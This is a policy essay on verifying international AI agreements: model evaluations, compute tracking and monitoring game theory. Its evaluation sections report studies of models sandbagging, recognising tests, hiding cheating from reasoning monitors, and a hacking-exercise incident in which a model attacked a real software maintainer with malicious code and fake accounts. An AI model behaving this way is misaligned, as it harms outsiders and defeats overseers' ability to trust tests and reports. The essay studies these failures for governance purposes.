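The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows each problem. States negotiated it in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus, so India was able to block the text there in August 1996. Australia got around this by taking the same text to the General Assembly, which needed only a majority and adopted it within weeks by 158 votes to 3. But changing the forum could not bring the treaty into force, because that requires ratification by 44 named states. Thirty years later, several of them, including the United States and China, have still not ratified it.

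In AI talks, the clearest sign of a bad forum would be a third state blocking a clause that both leading powers accept. Another would be months of argument about membership, voting rules or the location of the secretariat after the delegations have agreed on the substance. The forum may also be the problem if states sign readily but don't follow through because no one has the staff or mandate to remind them. The remedies are fairly simple: a different venue, a majority vote, a small permanent staff, or a rule that brings a treaty into force once the states that matter have ratified it.

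When a government says it objects only to the forum, a negotiator can ask which forum it would accept and offer the same text there. The United States has called the UN's work on AI an overreach, but it might respond differently to a text it could negotiate directly with Beijing. If it rejected the same text in a forum it had chosen, the negotiator would know that the UN was not the reason for its refusal.

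## Establishing what the models can do and how they behave

Any agreement on frontier AI will have to define which models or conduct it forbids, and somebody will have to establish whether a particular model violates those terms. Chatham House argues that agreements cannot proceed without a shared basic assessment of risk, and that enforcement becomes impossible if the parties keep disputing who is complying. During the Cold War, each side could count the other's missile silos in satellite photographs. But a dangerous AI model and a harmless one are both large files of numbers, so governments have to rely on tests and on what developers tell them.

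### Secrecy and ignorance

Governments lack facts about models for two reasons. First, developers may keep secret what data they used, how they trained a model and how often it misbehaved in internal tests. Second, even developers do not know some of the facts, because nobody can yet work out from a model's parameters what it will do in an untested situation.

Laws and treaties can make AI developers less secretive, but only research can answer questions about the models that the developers can't answer themselves. If OpenAI gave the Chinese government a complete copy of its best model and all the training records, Chinese scientists would learn a great deal about how to build such a model. They still couldn't say for certain whether it would ever attack a power grid.

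*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a study led by researchers at Stanford University, gives a rough measure of secrecy by scoring developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, computing, testing and users. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in December 2025, but the fall is hard to interpret because the researchers changed some questions and added companies. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 and xAI 14. The two Chinese developers scored below most of their American competitors, but the gap is small, and none of these companies discloses half of what the index asks for.

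Chinese developers disclose different things from American ones. Many publish the weights of their best models along with technical papers, and DeepSeek included safety tests in a peer-reviewed article in *Nature* in September 2025. They disclose much less about their training data. Chinese law requires a security assessment for many public services, but it does little to help foreigners evaluate the models, because the test questions are mostly about forbidden content and the detailed results go to the regulator. Under the technical standard behind the assessment, developers should sample at least 1,000 questions, and the model should answer at least 90% of them acceptably.

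Open weights let foreign governments run their own tests without asking permission. The UK AI Security Institute tested the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and found their hacking abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The Chinese government cannot do the same with the leading American models, because they are closed and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer them in China. The US government can therefore examine China's published models more thoroughly than the Chinese government can examine America's, but neither can examine the other country's unreleased models.

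### How much a clean test record proves

Evaluations cover only a tiny part of the situations in which a model will be used. If a model fails at an unknown rate *p*, the chance that it passes all *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When it does pass them all, the usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/*n* for large *n*.

A thousand tests without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. A failure rate of 0.3% is tolerable for rude answers but far too high for an AI agent attacking a hospital.

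The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, and they often don't. Evaluators limit how much compute a model can use, and AISI found that raising the usual limits changes how capable an agent appears and how fast the frontier seems to be moving. Two governments could therefore test the same model honestly and disagree about what it can do because one of them paid for more compute. Cheating can inflate scores by letting a model pass a task without the skill the task is meant to measure. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

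Evaluation awareness further weakens the evidence from a clean record. Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests and behaves well whenever it does. Out of a thousand clean tests, only about a hundred show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. The upper bound on its failure rate in ordinary use then rises from 0.3% to 3%, or 30,000 failures in a million. The evaluators would not know the 90% figure, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among other limitations, that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

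A government trying to evade an agreement could also have a model trained to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI published a study of this in December 2025. It was run as a game in which one team hid the abilities of some models and another tried to identify them. The second team tried ten methods and could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the others. Further training did bring out the hidden abilities, but an inspector would need access to the weights to train the model.

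### When the written reasoning misleads

Evaluators who don't trust a model's behaviour in tests can examine its written reasoning. If a model writes that it is about to cheat, a monitor can stop it. An experiment at OpenAI shows that this reasoning can easily become misleading.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, trained a model on coding tasks. It sometimes cheated by making its program pass the tests without doing the work, and it often wrote down the plan first, so a second model that read its reasoning could catch it. The researchers then penalised the first model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, it went on cheating but largely stopped writing about it, so anyone who read only its reasoning would have wrongly concluded that it had become more honest.

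The experiment covered only coding tasks at one company, but the mechanism is simple enough to expect elsewhere. A treaty clause that penalised developers for suspicious reasoning would give them a motive to train their models to hide it. The other parties could rely on written reasoning only if they knew how the developer had trained the model, which is among the things developers most want to keep secret.

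The evidence may also become scarcer. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warns that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

### The British replays

AISI had a more serious problem in July 2026, when it gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against hacking were turned off. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it attempted a supply-chain attack, which targets a victim by corrupting software the victim relies on. It submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

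No real-world harm resulted, according to AISI (2026). AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute discovered the behaviour on 28 July, after its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. At a failure rate of nine in 43, a test of 20 runs would have had a better than 99% chance of showing at least one such failure. Tests are good at finding failures this common, but it was harder to establish what the model's conduct meant.

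Mythos 5 had written that the maintainer was a fictional character in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that was why it attacked. On a long task, a model periodically works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer and the internet were real, and let the model continue with a simulator in place of the outside world.

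Mythos 5 kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, about four additions were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When the summary included an explicit instruction not to attack, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An inspector who had only interviewed the model would have misjudged how it behaved.

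The model's reasons for treating the maintainer as fictional were often poor. For example, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. Its invalid arguments always favoured carrying on, so the researchers suspect "motivated reasoning". They warn that this reasoning can also mislead a monitor by making the attack look permissible.

The team then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a clearly stated target, to find out whether the problem was more widespread. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason found in its written reasoning.

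| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
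| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because an attack looked too difficult, so it might do worse where attacking is easier.

Anthropic's newer models look much safer than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to raise the possibility that someone was testing their conduct, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore decline to attribute the improvement to better training. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on this point.

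That disagreement is good evidence that ignorance is a separate problem from secrecy. The organisations come from allied countries and had worked together closely, and a small group at each had read the same unredacted transcripts. They still could not agree on why the newer models behaved better. American and Chinese officials would start with less evidence and much less goodwill. However, the results come only from hacking exercises with the safeguards off, so they are weak evidence of how often these models would misbehave in an office.

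### Who holds the evidence

AISI had its own transcripts because it had run the tests. Outsiders learn about most of what happens inside a company only from what the company shows them.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developer's intentions, as "low", up from "very low" in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this claim for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

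The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote, though it did neither. Even so, examples withheld from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A government that had read only the public version would have been too reassured. There can be good reasons to withhold such examples, since publishing the gaps in a monitoring system would help anyone trying to get around it.

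Anthropic gave a different reason for the redactions in METR's next study, published on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a hard problem for any agreement on AI that improves AI, because the best evidence of how fast the process is going may also help a competitor speed it up.

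Developers can also be wrong about their own models. On 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January, which the company came across in August while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The company corrected the record only because it had the transcripts and an outside evaluator had asked to see them.

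Anthropic also had an eleven-month gap in its safeguards, from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported the gap, drawing on the August risk report. Anthropic appears in so many of these examples partly because it gives outsiders access and publishes what went wrong, so a developer with no such record may simply have disclosed less.

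### What negotiators cannot settle

If a treaty banned any model that tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in more than 5% of AISI's exercises, it would ban four of the eight models. OpenAI could fairly object that GPT-6 Astra might act differently on the real internet, because in 89% of runs it correctly wrote that the responses it was getting were fabricated. If the treaty also banned preparing such an attack, every model except Opus 5.5 would have violated that rule in at least some runs. Each side would want the version of the treaty that its own models passed.

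Even a single number can be hard to apply. Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. This disagreement was between a company and an evaluator it had invited in. If a treaty had required a halt at that threshold, a rival government would have had strong reason to insist that the company had crossed it.

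Denials are just as hard to verify. Suppose Beijing had asked Washington at the start of August how many times Anthropic's models had broken into real systems during the company's tests. An honest answer would have been three, which was wrong. When the correction came in September, Beijing could not have told whether the first answer was an honest mistake or a cover-up. A falsely accused government could clear itself only by opening records that it wants to keep secret. These difficulties are one reason many proposals limit compute instead of behaviour.

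### Letting outsiders in

Outside evaluators gained much better access to AI companies in 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the danger from AI agents working inside the companies. In October, Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff roughly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessors, along with company hardware and desks. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

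This is an improvement, because METR can now publish conclusions that the company dislikes. But the November redactions show that readers may not see the evidence behind them. The American public may trust METR anyway, but a Chinese official has no particular reason to trust an American organisation's word about an American company, and American officials would have the same doubts about a Chinese evaluator.

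In the British investigation, a few researchers from each organisation read the unredacted transcripts, and a larger group read versions with the sensitive parts removed. Two rival governments could adopt a similar compromise, with each naming a few readers to examine the records of a particular incident. Records of one incident would reveal far less than the model weights, which China is unwilling to open to inspectors. The readers could at least establish what had happened, even if they disagreed about why.

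### Testing models together

Joint testing can show whether a disagreement comes from the model or from the method. In late 2024, Britain and the United States jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In 2026, they jointly assessed the hacking abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models.

The wider network of AI institutes has held several exercises of its own. The first, in 2024, used Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 and showed that small differences in method could change the results. A 2025 exercise on AI agents covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul to continue drawing up best practice.

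These exercises have produced better methods, and institutes that know one another's methods are less likely to mistake a technical difference for bad faith. But China has so far been involved mainly as the maker of models that others test, and an assessment by two Western governments will not persuade Beijing that a Chinese model is dangerous.

An open-weight model would be the easiest kind to test with Chinese experts, because nobody would have to reveal secrets. The institutes could agree on a method, run the tests separately and then compare results. They would have to leave out the most sensitive tests, because a good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen contains knowledge that no government wants to pass to a rival. The exercise would also reveal nothing about unreleased models, which are often the most powerful. It would still be worth doing, because governments will not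 agree about a model that only one of them can examine if they cannot agree about one they both have.

### Reporting in the same form

The easiest remedy is for developers everywhere to report their tests in the same form. Several have promised to publish results, but in vague terms. When asked about the missing safety details for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google told Fortune (2025) that the model had been tested before release. That may well have been true, but outsiders could not see what the tests had found.

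A useful form would give the exact version of the model, the number of runs, the number of failures and the compute allowed. It would also say how often the model appeared to recognise a test, and whether training had rewarded or penalised anything in its written reasoning. Like METR's reviews, it would briefly state who could redact the text and whether the redactions affected the conclusions. With these details, a foreign expert could calculate the 3/*n* bound and notice if a reassuring claim rested on only 50 runs.

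Rivals can adopt the same form without seeing each other's models, so it could come first, even though anyone could fill it in falsely. Joint tests on open-weight models could follow. Deeper access would have to wait until both sides had some reason to trust the results.

### Can shared ignorance help?

Countries also have reasons to cooperate if none of them knows how to make its models reliable. Each could gain from the others' research, and a rival's accident could hurt everyone. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, led by the Chinese scientist Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, lists "insufficient interpretability" among the weaknesses of the technology itself. Its named experts and contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud and Tencent. Chinese and Western researchers do not have to agree about export controls to work on interpretability.

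How much rivals can safely share depends on the subject. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines whether joint work would advance dangerous abilities, expose sensitive information or create openings for sabotage, and concludes that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable areas. Other safety research is riskier to share, because explaining how a model works may help someone build a better one, and a catalogue of its failures would help an attacker.

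Shared ignorance can also make a limit harder to agree on. When nobody knows how dangerous a model is, a government that wants to continue can choose the more comforting interpretation. Uncertainty about the threshold discourages cooperation, as it does in the climate games that Mengesha cites. The hopeful argument therefore supports joint research and common tests, which require little sacrifice from either side. Its support for a halt is much weaker, because a government giving up a commercial or military advantage will want to know what danger it is avoiding.

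### Finding out whether opacity is the obstacle

If both governments accept a prohibition in principle but cannot agree on the technical annex, the opacity of the models is probably holding up the negotiation. Their experts will argue about the number of test runs, the compute allowed, the model version and who keeps the transcripts. If the argument is instead about which country would lose its lead, better tests will not help much.

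A negotiator can check whether opacity is blocking an agreement by proposing a trial on an open-weight model, with the test and the pass mark fixed in advance. If the two sides reach the same verdict on that model but not on closed ones, secrecy is the problem, and they should work on access. If they have the same model and transcripts and still disagree in good faith, they need better science and, in the meantime, a rule based on something easier to measure. If they agree that the model has failed and one government still refuses any limit on models like it, something other than opacity stopped the agreement.

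## Checking that the other side keeps its word

A government that stops building more powerful models takes a large risk if it can't tell whether its rival has stopped too. Most verification proposals rely on counting chips and large training runs, because inspectors can observe those, whereas nobody can yet certify how a model will behave.

### Why verifiers would count chips

Compute is easier to control than data, algorithms or finished models, as Ansari explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Governments can keep advanced chips from particular buyers. The number of operations in a training run also roughly indicates how capable the model will be.

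A limit on training takes effect before a dangerous model exists. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Barnett points out that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, small enough to fit on a portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Once a dangerous model existed, inspectors would have to watch every small cluster able to run it.

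The weakness of counting compute is that better algorithms keep lowering the amount needed for a given ability. Barnett cites estimates that this amount falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. An ability that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take 10²⁴ in about two years at the slowest of these rates, and in about seven months at the fastest. A fixed ceiling would therefore permit increasingly dangerous models, so the parties would have to keep lowering it.

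### The parts of a scheme

A complete scheme has five parts. The table draws on Ansari's ratings of 20 hardware mechanisms and on *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals.

| Task | What governments could do now | Scale at which it works | Still to develop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare data centres | Require owners to report chips and large training runs | Any size, if owners are honest | Independent checks on the reported figures |
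| Track chips | Watch the few factories that make them, analyse trade data | Nearly all new advanced chips | A global registry and location checks (near-term), tamper-resistant versions (research) |
| Find undeclared sites | Use satellites, power records and informants | About 10,000 H100s and above | Reliable detection of smaller or deliberately hidden sites |
| Confirm what declared chips do | Send inspectors, measure power use, switch chips off | Any declared site, at a high cost in staff | Meters inside chips, cryptographic records of training |
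| Respond to violations | Demand explanations, stop chip sales, resume development | Depends on political will | Chips that stop working without a renewed licence |

**Declaring data centres.** Each party would first list its data centres and the advanced chips in them. Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report large clusters and training runs, which Ansari takes as evidence that such reporting is practical. However, the American, European and British arrangements he examined all rely on the companies' own figures.

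Public records already allow a rough check. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace most of the others, leaving around a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has matched only 15% of the chips to particular buildings, partly because it looked only for large sites.

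New chips are easier to track than those already sold. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at a few factories could record each chip before it ships.

A chip could also help prove its location. A server sends it a coded message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This would show whether the chip was in Texas or Shanghai, but not in which building. Ansari cites an estimate that a software version would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

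Simpler methods include auditor-directed video tours of a data centre and short-notice requests to return randomly chosen chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) assesses both and notes that they detect violations but do not prevent them. Export enforcement could serve as a trial for a later treaty. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised places, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*.

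**Finding undeclared sites.** A country can use satellites to look for large data centres without the other side's permission, mainly by spotting their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection mostly works for sites with at least about 10,000 H100s, which draw about 10 megawatts, and is much harder for smaller ones.

Koopmanschap and Barten's figure comes from a single analysis by Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that one study can show detection is possible at this scale but cannot establish the smallest detectable site. Intelligence agencies may do better than open research, but the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undetected sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

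Whether that is good enough depends on the ceiling in the agreement. A site with 10,000 H100s is tiny compared with Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site, one of the largest known AI data centres, which has the computing power of about 700,000, according to Epoch AI. But if each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum, 10,000 of them would perform 10²⁴ operations in three days, 10²⁵ in a month and 10²⁷ in eight years.

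The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set ceilings across this whole range. The strictest, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Satellites alone could not enforce that limit. They would be much more useful for enforcing a ceiling of 10²⁷, although a hidden site with 100,000 H100s could exceed even that in under ten months.

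People may notice secret projects that satellites miss. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expects whistleblowing and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways of finding such projects. He suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

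**Confirming what declared chips do.** Inspectors could visit declared sites today. They could also install cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the results match. Researchers have built software that recognises AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to fool it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes gathering evidence from a cluster's network traffic so that neither side has to trust the other's chips, but it does not address undeclared clusters.

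The least intrusive methods are also the least developed. A meter inside each chip could count operations and report only the total. Cryptographic records could show that a training run matched its declaration without revealing the model. Ansari judges that both need research. He cites an estimate that chipmakers would take 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that another four years would pass before enough data centres had them. If work began now, a treaty could not rely on these controls until sometime between 2032 and 2035.

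An earlier agreement would need a cruder fallback. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot confirm, and inspectors would check that the chips stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable, but the owners would lose all income from those chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not specify what should happen after inspectors find a violation. Governments can write strong powers into a treaty and then never use them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but Scher points out that no member has ever demanded one.

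Stronger responses include cutting off chip supplies and, in Barnett's extreme case, military force. Chips that need regularly renewed licences could make the response automatic, but whoever issued the licences could also shut down another country's data centres. Ansari expects many states to find that unacceptable.

### How long monitoring can hold an agreement together

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how much monitoring a pause would need and whether two rivals would pay for it. In his model, the leader is six months ahead. If the leader stopped, the follower would take 12 months to catch up, because it makes most of its progress by learning from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes.

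The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then chooses whether to pause or to advance in secret. A country that discovers cheating in time can resume development, which leaves both with the payoff from racing.

Gan gives each country a value of 1 for surviving and divides a further 4 according to who ends up in control. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both race.

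| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances in secret and the rival does not respond | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

If the chance of catching a cheater in time is *q*, cheating is worth 1.0*q* + 3.2(1 − *q*) on average. This falls to 2.5, the value of pausing, when *q* is about 32%. Monitoring can therefore deter cheating even if it would fail to catch most cheaters in time.

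Monitoring must reach that 32% before the follower could catch up. Computing capacity keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that started cheating later would catch up faster. Catching up would take 12 months if it started cheating at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after one year, and 5.7 months if it started after two. With less time to catch a cheater, the countries need more intensive monitoring. Eventually the monitoring costs more than the 1.5 that each country gains from pausing instead of racing, and they no longer have a reason to continue the pause.

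| Assumptions | How long cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| Gan's main example | To month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | To month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The response takes two months to carry out | To month 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | To month 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

In the half-cost case, the model stops applying after month 31.8, because the planned 36-month pause would then end before a cheater could catch up.

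The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, so they are not forecasts. He also assumes that total compute doubles every six months regardless of the agreement, but a treaty that capped chip production could slow that growth and push the dates back. In the model, every finding is true and public, whereas real governments would argue about the evidence. Even when monitoring works in the model, both countries might race, because each will race if it expects the other to.

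A government might want to be confident of catching cheating as well as deterring it. At the 32% level, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that chance to 10% at the start of the pause would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. By these numbers, the gains from cooperating would cover the cost of making cheating unattractive, but not the cost of being confident of catching it.

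Greater danger does not necessarily make the agreement last longer. In another version of Gan's model, a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. At first, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating by racing, so its threat to resume development is not credible. Safety research during the pause makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. Cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4.

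### How a small hidden share grows

Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total capacity grew at the same rate, it would reach 20 times its starting size in about 3.3 years (ln 20 ÷ ln 2.5). If 5% of the total always remained hidden, the hidden capacity would by then equal all the capacity that existed when the parties signed an agreement.

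This is only an illustration, because the estimate covers new capacity and the total may grow at a different rate. Growth in hidden capacity also matters much more during a pause, when the permitted frontier stands still, than during a race, when the leaders' own projects grow quickly too. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

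The best remedy is to track new chips from the factory. If none reach hidden sites, the undeclared stock can't grow, and inspectors mainly have to find the chips that were already hidden when the agreement began. The eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare focus more on supervising declared chips than on controlling new ones or finding hidden ones, which is a poor balance if capacity is growing this fast.

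### Why research is harder to verify than training

A ceiling on training will not last unless governments also slow the research that makes smaller training runs more powerful. That research is harder to detect than a large training run, which needs an industrial site, because an experiment may need only one machine. Scher cites a study which found that around half of the algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 were developed with the computing capacity of fewer than eight H100s. He knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size in the world.

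Checking compliance is hard, but two things help. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need the big clusters that inspectors can watch. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, and a government would struggle to recruit many of them into a secret project unnoticed. But counting researchers will reveal much less if AI systems take over the research.

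Scher lists 28 possible checks, including interviews, resident auditors, advance registration of research plans and automated code review. One of the most useful would be checking the code of training runs on declared clusters for unpublished methods. This would make it hard to use secret discoveries at the largest sites.

Making the research a crime would discourage most people from doing it. Scher guesses that the amount of research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its former level, though he calls this speculative. He also warns that governments could misuse the checks for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. An agreement to limit AI could therefore give governments new ways to watch scientists, and negotiators will have to decide how much of this surveillance they can defend at home.

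### Trade secrets and military sites

Inspectors who learn enough to confirm what a training run does may also learn how to copy it, because its code and data are a large part of what a competitor wants. This is a problem for American companies as well as for China, which in Chatham House's view cannot accept outside access to model weights.

This objection is stronger for some checks than for others. An inspector can count chips, read a power meter or confirm that a machine is off without seeing any model weights. Beijing could therefore accept a limit on the number or size of clusters more easily than a rule about what happens inside them. But chip counts would still show a rival how much computing power the armed forces have and where it is.

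Military sites are even harder to check. Barnett notes that governments may refuse to include the chips at these sites, yet each side would want assurance that the other's bases contained no large undeclared cluster. Even an honest government would find this hard to prove. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) treats the difficulty of proving such a negative as a separate problem from the conflict between transparency and security.

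Rival states have accepted some exposure before. The United States and the Soviet Union allowed intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. For AI, Scher suggests software that would review a developer's code and report only whether it broke the rules. Both sides would first have to trust the software. Chinese and Western researchers have at least begun to discuss such problems together in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026).

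Gan's monitoring cost covers money and staff but not the secrets that monitoring exposes. If governments count those too, the total could easily be more than double his figure, which in his main example is high enough to rule out cooperation from the start.

### Is lasting restraint possible?

Steven Koonin, a former US under secretary for science, argues in *Regulating AI Development* (2026), a working paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, that three features of AI rule out a comprehensive treaty. The first concerns verification. Nuclear programmes need large plants and rare materials, and makers of biological weapons may have to order DNA that suppliers can screen. Koonin writes that AI development has no comparable signature, and that a small group can work with published methods and rented computers.

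Koonin also argues that countries keep promises only when doing so requires little sacrifice. Climate agreements have repeatedly fallen short for this reason, and restraint on AI would mean forgoing military as well as economic power. Democracies' compliance would be visible, but authoritarian states could cheat in secret. AI also has far more beneficial uses than nuclear weapons, so doctors, farmers and software developers would press their governments to end any restraint.

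His argument about verification is too broad to apply to frontier AI development. A site with 700,000 H100s draws about 1.1 gigawatts, and its chips come from a handful of suppliers, so inspectors would have plenty to check. His argument holds up better for small experiments and models that already exist. The argument from self-interest is stronger, but it does not show that restraint must fail. In Gan's example, both countries do better by pausing than by racing, and the question is whether the checks would be too burdensome.

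The argument from beneficial uses depends on what the agreement prohibits. The regime Barnett describes would ban training above a ceiling but let people keep using existing models, so a hospital would keep its current diagnostic tools but have to do without better ones. The pressure to lift the ban would probably grow as the pause went on.

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, whose staff also drafted the treaty with the 10²⁴ ceiling. He argues that governments can cheaply preserve the option of stopping later, even if they are not ready to stop now, and identifies 15 ways they might lose it. Five would be almost impossible to reverse, including the development or release of a catastrophically dangerous model and continued algorithmic progress, since a published algorithm cannot be recalled. He classes four as reversible, among them states' refusal to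 accept international verification.

He recommends that governments now track existing chips, keep the chip supply chain concentrated, develop monitoring technology, require developers to report what their models can do, and start exchanging information with rivals. He wants early action because nobody knows where the point of no return lies.

These steps have drawbacks, though much smaller ones than a halt would have. Barnett proposes limiting small buyers' direct purchases of chips and offering them cloud access instead, which would leave poorer countries dependent on foreign data centres. China is also unlikely to help preserve a supply chain that its rivals can cut off.

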